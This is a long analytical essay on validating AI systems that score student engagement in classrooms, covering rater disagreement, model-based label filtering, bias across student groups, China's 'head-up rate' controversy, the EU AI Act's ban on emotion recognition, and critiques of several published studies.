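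When several standards are defensible, investigators can keep the spread of ratings instead of reducing it to one label. If six of ten raters label an interval "engaged" and four label it "disengaged", a system that gives a 60% probability of "engaged" describes their judgement better than one that gives either label a probability of 100%. The spread also limits agreement, because a system that must choose one label can match at most six of the ten raters.

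The disadvantage is the expense of using many raters, since three give only a crude distribution and a single teacher gives none. A 6–4 split also looks the same whether the four raters in the minority were careless or noticed something the other six missed, so investigators still need the raters' reasons.

### Does a model's agreement identify good labels?

Developers can also use a model to decide which human labels to trust. In November 2025, *Vision Large Language Models Are Good Noise Handlers in Engagement Analysis* tested this on EngageNet, a collection of short videos of people using an online learning platform. Experts had given each clip one of four engagement levels. A vision-language model answered 15 yes-or-no questions about gaze, expression, posture and distractions, then chose a level. The researchers called an expert's label "accepted" if the model chose the same level and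 "rejected" if it did not. Of 1,071 labels, 485 were accepted and 586 were rejected.

A conventional engagement classifier matched 82% of the accepted labels but only 58% of the rejected ones. The researchers interpret this gap as sensitivity to label noise. But clips that are easy for one model are often easy for another, so a gap could appear even if every label were correct.

The researchers also asked ten people with experience of emotion analysis to rate 50 of the clips. These people matched the accepted labels slightly less often than the others. They should have matched them more often if the model had separated reliable labels from unreliable ones.

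| | Accepted labels | Rejected labels | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same level as the original label | 42.0% | 50.5% | 46.25% |
| Within one level | 82.5% | 95.0% | 88.75% |

The sample was apparently split evenly, so each group had only about 25 clips and the differences could be due to chance. This is too little evidence to show that the rejected labels were better, but it does not suggest they were worse. The researchers acknowledge that the accepted clips remained ambiguous.

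Such a filter could reject many correct labels. For a rough estimate, suppose 80% of the human labels are correct and the model is right half the time, with independent errors spread evenly over the wrong levels. The accepted labels would be 92% correct, up from 80%, but the filter would reject 57% of all labels, and about 71% of those would be correct. The results also depended on the model's settings. Using 16 frames per clip instead of eight raised the number of accepted labels from 485 to 543, although the clips and human labels were the same.

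In a second dataset, PAFE, the two models may share errors. Its labels came mainly from students, who reported during an online lecture whether they were focused. The conventional classifier matched 96% of the labels that the vision-language model accepted but only 18% of those it rejected. Because there were only two categories, the classifier agreed with the vision-language model whenever it contradicted a rejected label. The published figures therefore imply that the two models gave the same answer for roughly nine clips in ten, although each matched only about three-quarters of the labels or slightly fewer.

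Many students may have reported their attention wrongly. Or both models may have relied on appearance and classified students as focused when they faced the screen but were thinking about something else, in which case the filter would reject truthful reports of hidden inattention. Both models may also have output "focused" most of the time.

The researchers trained first on clips where the model matched the human label or missed it by two or three levels, assuming that such large gaps were the model's mistakes. They then added the clips with a one-level gap, dividing the weight between the label and the model's answer instead of discarding the clips or replacing their labels. On EngageNet, this improved accuracy for three of six combinations of features, by at most 1.21 percentage points, or 13 clips. The best result, 68.9%, came from the classifier without the model's help. Training in a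 single stage lowered accuracy by 3.5 to 5 points in the three settings reported. Gains were larger on a dataset of self-reports, but the original classifier had done very poorly there.

All these tests used the original labels as the reference, so even the gains don't show that the classifier became better at recognising engagement. The remaining errors suggest that the method has trouble with quiet students. Many people who watched calmly, with a steady gaze and little expression, were labelled "highly engaged", but the classifier trained with the model's help often rated them one level lower. A filter that rejects those labels may be removing hard cases rather than noise.

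Using several models as judges may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that accurate models shared more of their errors, as did models from the same developer. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) tested models on whether claims were true and found that choosing different model families barely reduced the overlap in errors. *JABER* (2026) therefore proposes a quality-control method that treats agreement between AI judges as possible evidence of a correct label or of a shared bias, and reassesses both possibilities as new judgements arrive.

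Labels on which the model and the human rater agree need checking as well as the disputed ones. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) reviewed 46 texts on which leading models had disagreed with human annotators and found that many of the supposed model errors were the annotators' mistakes. Correcting these would have raised GPT-4o's accuracy to 91%, but the paper called that conclusion premature because it had not checked for mistakes in the texts on which the models and annotators agreed.

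To check a filter on engagement labels, researchers can draw random clips from both the accepted and rejected groups and have new raters judge them without knowing which group each clip came from. These raters should hear the audio and know what the lesson required. If the rejected labels are wrong much more often than the accepted ones, the filter is finding noise. If the rejected labels are mostly correct ones for note-takers and quiet listeners, the filter is removing students the system needs to learn about. The test data should stay unfiltered in either case.

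## Evidence other than agreement, and the use made of the score

A school that buys an engagement score usually wants to learn more from it than how a rater would judge engagement, such as whether students are learning or whether a lesson needs changing. Agreement with a rater supports such conclusions only indirectly, and not at all where the rater and the system make the same mistake, so the school also needs other evidence.

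Some of the other evidence comes from outcomes that should accompany engagement. Students with high scores should tend to report more interest and learn more from the same lesson. The score should change when the lesson changes in a way that affects engagement, and it should correlate less with things that only resemble engagement, such as obedience. Once a school uses the score, it also matters whether the errors fall evenly on different groups of students and whether anybody benefits when teachers act on it.

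### Self-reports and a knowledge test in three university lessons

Goldberg and colleagues (2019), in *Attentive or Not?*, collected several of these kinds of evidence in one study. They filmed 52 students at a German university in three seminar sessions on statistics, all taught by the same instructor, who did most of the talking. Afterwards the students took a test on the material and answered questions about their cognitive engagement, involvement and interest during the session.

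Three raters scored each student second by second on the joystick scale that Sümer and colleagues later used in a school. The raters did not know the students' test results or answers. The intraclass correlation for a single rater averaged 0.65, and the researchers used the mean of the three raters' scores.

These human ratings correlated between 0.49 and 0.62 with the three self-report measures, which together explained 42.9% of the variation in the ratings. The correlation with the knowledge test was weaker, between 0.30 and 0.42, but it remained when the researchers allowed for cognitive ability, prior interest and other characteristics. The researchers did not test students on the same material beforehand, so some students may have looked attentive and done well because they already knew it.

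Classmates, laptops and water bottles hid so many faces that the automated analysis covered only 30 students. For each of them, a model trained on the other students estimated the rating every second. The researchers then compared the model's average for the session with the raters' average.

| Features | Correlation with the human ratings |
|---|---|
| Head pose | 0.29 |
| Gaze direction | 0.44 |
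| Facial expression | 0.44 |
| Head pose and gaze | 0.61 |
| All three | 0.61 |

With 30 students, the 95% confidence interval around the correlation of 0.61 runs from about 0.32 to 0.80, so it is unclear which features are best. The correlations are also between session averages, so they can't show whether the software detected when a student's attention lapsed.

The researchers then looked at synchrony, or how similarly two students at the same desk behaved. Across the 26 pairs, the similarity of the neighbours' rating curves correlated at 0.78 with how engaged they were. When the software received the neighbour's features along with the student's own, its correlation with the human ratings improved by 9%. This version's average correlation with a single rater was 0.64, compared with 0.74 between two raters.

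The model did much worse on learning. Its estimates correlated only 0.08 with the knowledge test, compared with 0.43 with involvement, 0.39 with cognitive engagement and 0.26 with interest. A model can therefore follow the ratings fairly closely and still not reproduce their link with learning, which was the reason for copying them. The sample is too small to rule out a modest link between the model's estimates and test scores (the interval around 0.08 runs from about −0.29 to 0.43), but the study gives no good evidence of one.

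The synchrony result also needs some caution. The similarity measure compares the level of the two curves as well as their ups and downs, so two students with steadily high ratings count as similar even if their small fluctuations don't match. Part of the 0.78 may therefore reflect similar rating levels rather than synchrony. A feature that improves results on average can also be unfair to an individual. If the software lowers Lena's score because Omar fidgets beside her, that may be tolerable in research on lessons, but it would be hard to defend in a record about Lena.

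### When the score follows earlier marks or posture

Prior achievement can link engagement scores to test results even if the scores have nothing to do with what students learned in the lesson. Suppose a score correlates 0.40 with a test after the lesson, and students' earlier marks correlate 0.50 with the score and 0.70 with the test. The partial correlation, which holds earlier marks constant, is

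(0.40 − 0.50 × 0.70)/√((1 − 0.50²) × (1 − 0.70²)) = 0.08

so almost nothing is left. The link that Whitehill and colleagues found with the second test also weakened when they held the first test constant, though not by as much. This kind of adjustment can go too far, because some students have good marks precisely because they engage in lessons. A short test on the day's topic just before the lesson is a better control than last year's marks.

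Compliance is harder to separate from engagement, since an obedient student and an interested one may sit the same way. One check is to stop the lesson at unpredictable moments and ask students what the teacher has just explained. Among students with equally good posture, those who can answer should have higher engagement scores on average. If they don't, the system is probably measuring posture.

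A school can also plan changes in a lesson and predict how a valid score would respond. The teacher might explain new material, set a written problem, and then repeat an explanation of material the class mastered the week before. Engagement should stay high during the problem and drop during the repetition. A score that falls when students bend over the problem but is high when they face the board for the repetition has failed the test. The order of the activities should vary from class to class. It also helps to ask the students how engaged they were, because a class may be glad to hear a difficult explanation twice.

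### One action, two meanings

Abdelkawy and colleagues explain why posture and actions are hard to interpret without knowing the activity. A student who turns to talk to a neighbour during a lecture is probably disengaged, but the same movement is part of the task if the teacher has asked for a discussion. A student staring at a laptop may be solving the problem the teacher set, or browsing social media while the lecturer talks.

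Their system, from January 2026, uses classmates' actions as a clue. If one student types without pausing while hardly anyone else is taking notes, it can classify that student as disengaged. To measure how much this helped, they ran the system with and without the classmates' actions on 455 two-minute segments, 55 of which experts had labelled disengaged.

| For "disengaged" | Without classmates' actions | With classmates' actions |
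|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| Precision | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| F1 | 0.51 | 0.52 |

The published figures imply that false alarms fell from about 43 to 27, while the number of disengaged segments found fell from 34 to 29. That trade is worthwhile if false alarms are a serious problem, but it hardly supports the paper's claim that context is crucial for detecting disengaged students. The experiment also did not test the discussion example, because the recordings were all of lectures and the system's list of 13 actions did not include talking to a classmate.

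Classmates' behaviour is an uncertain guide to the assigned task. In a lecture where most students are on their phones, a student typing notes would look off-task by comparison. Taking the task from the teacher's plan would avoid this problem.

Even perfect recognition of actions would leave many errors in detecting disengagement. With actions labelled by hand, the same language model reached a recall of 0.69 and a precision of 0.67. Some students were doodling on tablets, which the action labels recorded as writing, and others were daydreaming while sitting as if they were listening.

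### Errors that fall on one group

A high overall figure can hide poor results for a small group. Suppose 10% of a school's students are learning the language of instruction and often look down at a dictionary or their notes. Both these students and the rest of the school are disengaged in 100 of every 1,000 intervals, and the system finds 70 of those 100 in each group. But it wrongly flags 20% of the language learners' engaged intervals, compared with 5% for other students.

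| Per 1,000 intervals | Other students | Language learners |
|---|---|---|
| Disengaged intervals found | 70 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| False alarms | 45 of 900 | 180 of 900 |
| Correct labels | 92.5% | 79% |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 61% | 28% |

Across the whole school, 91% of the labels are correct. Recall is the same in both groups, so a vendor who reported only recall could call the system fair, even though nearly three in four alerts about language learners are wrong.

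Biased reference ratings can hide this. Suppose the teacher also mistakes a lowered head for boredom, and so makes the same error as the system in 120 of the 180 false alarms, but makes no other errors. Measured against the teacher's ratings, the false alarm rate for language learners drops to 60 of 780, or 8%, and recall rises to 86%. The system seems almost as accurate for them as for everyone else. Comparing groups is therefore informative only if the investigators have first checked the reference ratings for bias.

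Even when error rates are equal across groups, alerts can be less reliable for one group than another, because reliability also depends on the proportion of each group's students who are disengaged. For most uses, the fairest comparison is how often the system flags engaged students in each group, since they are the ones false alarms harm.

The number of students limits what any of these comparisons can show. A school with four students who use hearing aids cannot estimate an error rate for that group, however many hours it records. It can still review each student's alerts with someone who knows that student, and count how often the system produced no score for them.

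### Whether anyone benefits

An accurate alert is useful only if the teacher notices it and responds in a way that helps the student. *Artificial intelligence in classroom management* (Fütterer, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 104 studies published up to March 2022. Most used software simply to replace human coders, and only seven described systems that gave real-time feedback or information. The reviewers could not systematically assess how well the algorithms worked or how far the results generalised. They call for randomised trials and for good evidence that attention trackers are more useful than teachers' judgements or students' own reports.

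In such a trial, a school could randomly choose the classes in which teachers see the display, while the system runs unseen in the others. The outcome should be something like a test on the material. The engagement score would be a poor outcome, because a teacher can raise it by telling everyone to sit up. A third set of classes could receive prompts at random times, regardless of the score. If their students improve just as much, the benefit comes from reminding teachers to look around the room, which a simple timer could also do.

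### The "head-up rate"

A dispute in China in November 2026 showed what can happen when a measure comes into use before anyone has published this kind of evidence. Nanjing University had refitted 113 classrooms over the summer under a contract worth about 31.5 million yuan. The tender specified face detection, face recognition, automatic headcounts and calculation of the head-up rate, according to Wang Xuanhui's report for the news site The Paper, *南京大学回应“智慧教室”争议* (2026).

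Students then received notice that the system would record attendance for a week. A screenshot showing figures for latecomers, attendance and raised heads spread online. One teacher warned a class that attendance would affect their marks and could even make them lose their exam result.

In its statement of 4 November, the university denied any link between attendance and marks. It described the attendance count as a pilot to support teaching reform, and attributed the screenshot to an online inspection at the Suzhou campus in May. It said the system did not collect facial or other biometric data "without authorisation", and no longer calculated the head-up rate because ways of learning in class had become more varied. The statement did not give an error rate for the measure or explain how staff had used it.

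Nanjing was not unusual. China Newsweek's *只有聊到交友、恋爱的话题，学生才会抬起头* (2026) reports that several universities, including Jiangnan University, use software to track the "three rates": attendance, students with their heads raised, and front-row seats filled. Some also track a fourth rate, for interaction.

Some administrators told reporters for Guangming Daily's *大学课堂评价需要什么样的标尺？* (2026) that they wanted figures they could compare, and others said they needed records for official evaluations or early warning of lessons going wrong. Chen Zhiwen (2026), in *高校为什么要查抬头率*, a column for Caixin, argues that this demand comes from a real and long-standing problem. A lecturer at a provincial university told Chen that in many classes there, 80% of the students were busy with their phones or other things.

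This is a good argument for addressing inattention, but it doesn't show that counting raised heads measures it. A lecturer interviewed by China Newsweek estimated that the head-up rate in his own classes was about 10%, and remembered a similar rate in the classes of the teacher his fellow students had liked best.

Mao Li (2026), in *建智慧教室要把“智慧”用对地方*, a comment in Science and Technology Daily, raises the familiar objection that some students look down to work and some daydreamers look up. Xu Gaoming, an education researcher quoted by Guangming Daily, says that students in the back rows occupy only a few pixels of a wide-angle picture.

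Students pretending to pay attention is a different problem, because it can ruin a measure that used to work. Another researcher, Gao Ming, told the newspaper that teachers warn students to look up when inspectors come, and that students raise their heads as the camera sweeps past. In a Beijing News commentary, *公众为何对“大学抬头率”这么敏感*, Ma Xiaolong (2026) recalls a magazine's similar finding from 2025. Nobody in these reports counted how often this happens, but the effect could be large.

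Suppose 60% of a class is attentive, and 80% of attentive students have their heads up, compared with 30% of the others. The head-up rate is then 60%, and head position distinguishes the two groups with an AUC of 0.75. The university then announces that the rate will have consequences, and 95% of attentive students and 90% of the others now keep their heads up. The rate rises to 93%, although nobody is paying more attention, and the AUC falls to about 0.53, close to guessing. A validation carried out before the rate had consequences would not reveal this, so the university has to repeat it afterwards.

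### Why a mark needs stronger evidence than a prompt

Liu Hong distinguishes between using classroom data to find something worth looking into and using it to pass judgement, and argues that the second requires a much fuller case for the measure's validity. The difference can be put in numbers. Acting on an alert makes sense if the chance that it is correct exceeds

cost of a false alarm/(cost of a false alarm + benefit of a correct alert)

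If helping a lost student does ten times as much good as a needless glance does harm, the teacher should look whenever the chance that the student is lost is above 1/11, or 9%. Even the alerts about language learners in the earlier table, which are correct 28% of the time, are above that threshold. But if the school considers it nine times as bad to take marks from an engaged student as to let a disengaged one keep them, alerts have to be correct more than 90% of the time, and the same system achieves that for no group of students.

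Unlike a glance, a deduction also stands unless someone challenges it, so Liu Hong wants universities to give students and teachers a way to explain what happened and have errors corrected.

Adding up a whole term of scores would not solve the problem, because systematic errors don't average out. With the error rates in the table, the system would flag 25% of Lena's intervals if she were a language learner and 11.5% of an equally engaged classmate's. Scoring more lessons would make this false difference look more certain.

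Ranking teachers also requires evidence that scores mean the same thing in different courses. Suppose students look up 75% of the time during an explanation and 15% of the time while solving problems. A lecturer who explains throughout gets a head-up rate of 75%, and one who gives half the lesson to problems gets 45%. The second lecturer would rank lower for setting problems, even if both classes were equally engaged.

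Mao Li writes that some Chinese universities link such figures directly to students' marks and teachers' performance reviews, but Li Mingliang, a professor quoted by Guangming Daily, says that only a few have tried to and that their schemes are not yet in operation. China Newsweek gives an example in which people, rather than cameras, do the inspecting. At one school of Wuhan University, attendance and raised heads make up 30% of the general evaluation of classroom teaching. Xu thinks the data are useful for diagnosis, but that their risks far outweigh their benefits in appraisal.

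### The European Union's ban

Some of these uses are illegal in the European Union regardless of the evidence. The AI Act, as Fütterer and colleagues quote it, prohibits AI systems used "to infer emotions of a natural person" in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since February 2025. Systems developed and used solely for scientific research are exempt, so a university may study a boredom detector even if a school could not buy it.

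A vendor that relabels "interest" as "attention" might still be covered by the ban, although the quoted wording does not mention attention and psychologists do not usually class it as an emotion. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, which are not binding, list an institution's use of emotion recognition to infer students' interest and attention as an example of a prohibited practice. Under the same guidelines, software that only tracks where students look during an online exam is permissible because it does not infer an emotion.

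The ban concerns inferences from biometric data, such as faces, voices and heart rates, so a detector that uses only a record of answers and clicks would normally fall outside it. Counting raised heads is a harder case. The count records posture, but a school that treats it as a measure of students' interest comes close to what the guidelines rule out, and should take legal advice before switching the counter on.

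## Reading published validation studies

A school considering an engagement system will usually see one impressive number first, such as 92% accuracy or 82% agreement. To find out what it means, someone has to read the paper and ask the same few questions each time, starting with who supplied the reference ratings.

The table below covers four studies. *SENSE* (Cheng, Liu and Yu, 2026) tests a system that evaluates lessons using video, sound and learning-platform logs. *Multimodal Assessment of Student Engagement* (Song, Sudiarta and colleagues, 2026) combines measures of brain activity, facial expression and posture. *AI-Based Classroom Engagement Monitoring* (Mehdizadeh, Barakati and Fraij, 2026) presents a prototype that labels students' faces on a live display. *A Multi-Modal Classroom Engagement Assessment and Seating Optimization Framework* (Xie, Yang and Liu, 2026) describes the seating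 system SetEasy.

| Question | Cheng and colleagues | Song and colleagues | Mehdizadeh and colleagues | Xie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who gave the reference ratings? | Five English teachers, acting as experts | Two annotators, plus a third for disputes | Two raters for images; students for a survey | The students |
| What did they rate? | Whole lessons | One student for ten seconds | Single images; moments in a lesson | Their own engagement in a whole lesson |
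| Base rates or spread of ratings | Not given | Not given | Given for images, not for the survey | Not given |
| Main result | Correlation of 0.89 | 92% accuracy, F1 of 94.87% | 87.3% accuracy; 82.4% agreement with survey | Typical error of 0.53 on a scale from 1 to 5 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.81 to 0.94 | None | None | None |
| Tested on new students? | No training on the ratings; teachers and classes not identified | Yes, about five | Yes, number not given | Yes, by cross-validation |
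| Missing data | Camera coverage above 90% | Unclear windows dropped, share not given | Not given | Faulty sensor data removed, share not given |
| Intended use | Feedback on teaching | Finding disengaged students | Live display and reports for teachers | Weekly seating plans |

### Practising teachers as raters

None of these four studies compares a multimodal system with the class's own teacher, student by student, and studies that do are hard to find. In *Assessing multidimensional student engagement in studio-based design learning*, Meng, Wang and Ruan (2026) similarly knew of no single public dataset for product design classes that combined multimodal recordings with teacher ratings, engagement labels and long-term outcomes.

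They therefore tested parts of their system on six unrelated datasets. One test used marked essays and short answers, although a diagram labels it "teacher-rubric and expert-scoring proxy validation", which sounds like teachers rating engagement. The researchers describe their results as evidence of feasibility, not as validation of a classroom system.

Cheng and colleagues come closest to a comparison with practising teachers. Five university English teachers, with an average of 11 years' experience, scored the same 48 English lessons without seeing the system's output. They rated engagement, three other aspects of the lesson and its overall quality on a five-level scale. The system's scores correlated at 0.89 with the teachers' average.

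This is good evidence that the system ranks lessons much as a panel of teachers would, but it is little evidence of how well the system judges individual students. The article does not make clear whether any of the five had taught the classes they rated. The correlation also seems to cover the whole evaluation, not engagement alone. For engagement, the average error was 5.8 percentage points, about a quarter of one step on the teachers' scale. It is hard to tell whether that is small, because the researchers do not report how large the error would have been if the system had given every lesson the average score.

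A panel is also a more reliable reference than one teacher. The intraclass correlation for the five teachers' average rating was 0.86, which the Spearman-Brown formula converts to about 0.55 for a single teacher. A school that checked the same system against one such teacher should expect a correlation of roughly 0.71 (0.89 × √(0.55/0.86)) rather than 0.89, even though the system would be no worse.

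The system's input included some information about learning outcomes, which a school may not have when it needs the score. With only video and sound, the correlation was 0.84. The researchers calculated the confidence interval of 0.81 to 0.94 as if the 48 lessons were independent, but several may have had the same teacher. They had not kept the identifiers needed to check this, and they rightly call their result internal validation.

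The study has much less student-level data: 960 observations, each of one student for 30 seconds. That is an average of 20 per lesson, equivalent to watching one student for ten minutes. The researchers do not explain why there were so few when the cameras had more than 90% coverage. The system labels a student disengaged if they spend more than 60% of the usable frames with their head down, off task or looking away, so it could label Lena disengaged for looking down to take notes for 19 seconds.

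Two trained annotators checked the labels on 480 windows. The methods section lists Cohen's kappa, recall, precision and a confusion matrix as results to be reported, but the article gives none of the values. A school would need those results to know whether the system can judge individual students.

### Rebuilding a confusion matrix

Song and colleagues recorded 36 first-year software students during six Python lessons. The students wore a headset with one electrode on the forehead, and a camera above the blackboard filmed their faces and posture. Two trained annotators labelled each ten-second window "engaged", "not engaged" or "unidentifiable" (kappa = 0.88), and a third person settled disagreements. Song and colleagues criticise teacher observation as subjective, but their study included no teacher ratings.

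The researchers report an accuracy of 92%, a precision of 93.67% and a recall of 96.1%, but no base rate or confusion matrix. We can reconstruct both if we assume that precision and recall are for the "engaged" class and treat the averages over five training runs as the results of a single test. Let *T* be the number of windows, out of 1,000, that both the system and the annotators labelled engaged.

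1. Recall implies that the system missed *T* × (1/0.961 − 1) = 0.0406*T* engaged windows.
2. Precision implies that it wrongly labelled *T* × (1/0.9367 − 1) = 0.0676*T* windows engaged.
3. Accuracy of 92% means 80 errors in 1,000 windows, so 0.1082*T* = 80 and *T* is about 740.
4. The errors are therefore about 30 and 50, which leaves 180 windows that both labelled not engaged.

| | Annotators: engaged | Annotators: not engaged | Total |
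|---|---|---|---|
| System: engaged | 740 | 50 | 790 |
| System: not engaged | 30 | 180 | 210 |
| Total | 770 | 230 | 1,000 |

A program that always answered "engaged" would be right 77% of the time and have an F1 of 87%. Chance agreement is (0.77 × 0.79) + (0.23 × 0.21) = 0.66, and kappa is about 0.77. A reader who had only the accuracy and F1 could assume that the two kinds of error were equally common, and would then estimate that 78% of windows were engaged and get the same kappa. On these figures, the system is much better than a program that always answers "engaged", but it misses 50 of the 230 disengaged windows (22%).

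The rest of the results do not fit this matrix. The researchers tested five other models on the same data, but the same calculation gives a different share of engaged windows for each.

| Model | Share of windows engaged, as implied by its results |
|---|---|
| Facial expression only | 19% |
| Posture only | 20% |
| Early fusion | 46% |
| Late fusion | 56% |
| Full system | 77% |
| Brain activity only | 89% |

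One test set can have only one base rate. The rows for face and posture would make sense if the researchers treated "not engaged" as the category to find, since the engaged share would then be 81% and 80%. Other rows may contain averages over both categories. But the researchers do not explain this, and another of their results is impossible if 77% of windows were engaged. They report an F1 for "engaged" of 38.71% for a version of the system with 81% accuracy, when it would have to be at least 86%.

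The matrix is plausible, but nobody outside the project can confirm it. The claimed improvement of 34.58 points in F1 over brain activity alone is even less certain, because the two figures may not measure the same thing.

The test also involved only about five students, because the researchers put 15% of the data in the test set and kept each student in one set only. The "± 0.48" beside the accuracy describes variation between training runs. If we again assume a correlation of 0.3 between results from the same student, five students provide about as much information as 17 independent ratings, however many windows there are. The confidence interval around the kappa of 0.77 would then run from about 0.4 to the maximum of 1.

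The researchers added brain activity partly to catch "pseudo-engagement", when a student only looks engaged. But the annotators could not see the brain data, so if a system correctly detected a convincing pretence, that would count as an error. A high score against the annotators' labels therefore can't show that the system detects pretence.

Removing the brain signal reduced F1 by 62.58 points, which is also odd because the annotators had worked from visible behaviour. The unexplained differences between rows may be responsible. Or the forehead electrode may have picked up blinks and facial movements, which the researchers tried to filter out, in which case the "cognitive" channel partly recorded behaviour the annotators could see.

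### Students as the reference

Mehdizadeh and colleagues filmed about ten hours of engineering lessons at two private institutions in Kuwait. They trained software to sort images of students' faces into five states: interested, disengaged, confused, tired and talking. Two raters labelled each image, and the researchers also collected students' self-reports every ten minutes to improve the labels. They do not state how well the raters agreed or what happened when a rater and a student disagreed.

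The paper's results table is better than most, because it gives precision, recall and the number of test images for every state. These figures give an estimated kappa of 0.82 and can be used to check the headline accuracy of 87.3%. Multiplying each state's recall by its number of images gives about 1,936 correct labels out of 2,250, or 86.0%, and rounding could change that by only half a percentage point. The headline accuracy is outside that margin, but the 85.7% given in a second table in the same paper is within it.

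The test set's 2,250 images are exactly 15% of 15,000, the approximate size of the full dataset after augmentation (adding altered copies of existing images). Some test images may therefore be near-copies of others, which would make the test set effectively smaller than 2,250. The test students did not appear in training, but the researchers do not report how many there were.

For the survey, the researchers paused lessons at 45 random moments over 12 sessions and asked students which of the five states they were in. The system gave the same answer as the students 82.4% of the time. The paper doesn't report the number of answers or the frequency of each state, so readers can't calculate a confidence interval or a kappa. If the states were as common as in the test images, kappa would be about 0.77. If about 80% of the answers were "interested", it would be closer to 0.5.

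It is also unclear how the researchers matched each answer to a face, since they designed the system not to identify individuals. The survey may not be a fully independent test, because students' reports had already helped to produce the training labels.

No teacher rated anyone in this study, although teachers are the intended users. The live display draws a box around each face with the predicted state, so mistakes about individuals matter even if the researchers emphasise class-level summaries. The system labelled 12% of the confused images "interested", which is particularly unhelpful because teachers are already most likely to overlook confused students who look interested.

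On the conference's website, the abstract by Mehdizadeh and Barakati (2026) refers to evaluations "across classrooms in Kuwait and the United States", but the American data in the full paper are images from AffectNet, a general collection of facial expressions. The researchers used these images because they were still waiting for permission to film in the United States. They acknowledge that the images lack a classroom context, but do not explain how the images got labels such as "talking".

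Before the researchers trained the software on local students, its accuracy in Kuwait was 67%. A school without labelled images of its own students should probably expect accuracy closer to 67% than to 87%.

Xie and colleagues relied on self-report throughout. After each lesson, students answered five questions about their engagement, including whether they had only pretended to take part.

The researchers report accuracy as root mean square error, the typical size of an error with extra weight for large ones. It was 0.53 for overall engagement, which was scored from 1 to 5. Whether that is good depends on how much the students' answers varied, which the paper does not report. If the answers had a standard deviation of 0.6, always predicting the average would give an error of 0.6, and the system would account for 22% of the variation. If the standard deviation was 1.0, the system would account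 for 72%.

The sample size is also unclear. According to the abstract, the four-week study covered 23 students and 331 classes, but one class could hardly have more than 80 lessons a week. Each of the 331 is more likely to be a record of one student in one lesson, which gives about 14 records per student.

The evidence that the new seating plans helped is a rise in the system's own score from 0.30 to 0.70, with no comparison class. If the higher figure is a forecast, part of the rise could come from choosing seats whose predicted scores happened to be too high. The paper's introduction gives a different result, an increase of about 45% after seven cycles, although the system makes one plan a week and the study lasted four weeks. The researchers recommend adding evaluations by teachers and classmates in future, which would at least provide an outcome not produced by the software.

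### When a trial relies on an untested score

Once a product is on sale, researchers in other fields may use its scores as though somebody had already validated them. *Effects of high-intensity interval training and moderate-intensity continuous training on classroom attention* (Zhang, You and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 72 fifth-year children at a Chinese primary school to six weeks of intense interval exercise, six weeks of steady running or their usual activities. The only measure of attention was a commercial camera system that scores head posture, gaze direction, eye openness and face detection.

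| Group | Attention score before | Attention score after |
|---|---|---|
| Intense intervals | 0.39 | 0.70 |
| Steady running | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| Usual activities | 0.42 | 0.55 |

According to the abstract, intense exercise improved attention significantly more than running did, but according to the results section, the two exercise groups did not differ significantly after the programme.

Zhang and colleagues cite no validation of the camera system. They call it objective and point out that no human rated the children. They list the lack of brain measurements as a limitation, but not the lack of any comparison with a teacher or observer.

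Random assignment partly protects the trial. If the software misjudged all three groups in the same way, a difference between them would still show that exercise had changed something the camera records, though that may not be attention. The researchers suggest that stronger core muscles may have improved the children's head posture, in which case exercise could raise the score by changing how children sit. The score also rose by 0.13 in the group that did no extra exercise, so other things affect it too.

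The scores are even harder to interpret because the researchers excluded every frame in which the software failed to detect a face. Suppose Omar's face is visible for 30 minutes of a 40-minute lesson and he looks towards the teacher for 18 of them, which gives a score of 60%. In a later lesson he spends more time with his head on the desk, so his face is visible for only 25 minutes. He again looks towards the teacher for 18 minutes, and his score rises to 72% although he was no more attentive.

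The published scores are puzzling in other ways. Face detection is one of the four components, and the intense-exercise group averaged 0.49 on it before the programme. If the researchers had already removed the frames without a face, it is unclear what the other 0.51 represents. After the programme, the same group's overall score was 0.70, lower than all four of its component scores (0.71 to 0.80). An ordinary average can't be lower than all its components, and the article doesn't include a formula for the overall score.

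In a second trial, *Effects of 6-week high-intensity interval training and moderate-intensity continuous training*, Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a camera system from the same company and described it in more detail. They compared the same kinds of exercise in 72 children, with 760 minutes of lessons recorded before and again after the programme. The system counted children as off task if their heads turned more than 30 degrees from the teacher or board for at least three seconds, or if their eyes stayed closed for more than two seconds. Under the first rule, a child who turned to listen to a classmate would count as off task.

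Ma and colleagues support these rules by citing work on estimating head position, monitoring drivers and predicting students' attention with Microsoft's Kinect camera. This research makes the rules seem reasonable, but it concerns other systems and doesn't show how accurate this one is in a primary school. Ma and colleagues also excluded segments in which more than 30% of the face was hidden or the software's confidence was low, and did not report how much of each child's time that removed.

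In this trial, the overall score rose from 0.59 to 0.73 with intense exercise and from 0.59 to 0.67 with running, and barely changed in the comparison group. Children of about the same age started at about 0.40 in the other trial. The gap in starting scores may be due to differences in the children, the lessons, the cameras or the formulas, and there is no way to tell which without an outside reference.

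Ma and colleagues are more careful about interpretation, describing their overall index as exploratory, not validated. Yet they conclude that both programmes were effective in improving classroom attention. A conclusion closer to what they measured would be that both programmes increased the time children spent facing the teacher or board.

Either team could have included a small validation in its trial. Observers who did not know each child's group could have rated random moments from all three groups before and after the programme, including moments when the camera lost the face. Comparing those ratings with the software's output would have shown whether its errors changed after weeks of exercise.

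### A reporting checklist

*Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), a study from a neighbouring field, shows that good reporting is not difficult. It tests whether language models and people give the same explanation for a student's mistakes in maths tutoring. The researchers chose a kappa of 0.70 as a benchmark in advance and stated that it was not a general threshold for validity. They report results for each category with confidence intervals, and keep "not applicable" as a label because recognising when the evidence is too weak for a diagnosis is part of the task. They calculated the intervals by resampling single items, but an engagement study would need to resample students.

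Readers should also check an abstract's claims against its own numbers. Almuniri and colleagues state in their abstract that their system surpassed two other types of model, but the accuracies they give for those models, 0.917 and 0.922, are both higher than their system's average.

A school can send the following list to a vendor before agreeing to a trial. Researchers can use it as an outline for their report.

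| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Claim | The kind of engagement, the timescale, and the decision the score will inform |
| Raters | Own teacher, trained observers, annotators or students; how many, and with what training |
| Raters' information | Live or recorded, with or without sound; knowledge of the task, students' marks and the system's output |
| Unit | Length of the interval, the rule for changes within it, and how each rating was matched to the right student and time |
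| Reliability | Agreement between raters before any discussion, for one rater or for an average |
| Sample | Numbers of students, classes, teachers and schools, as well as ratings |
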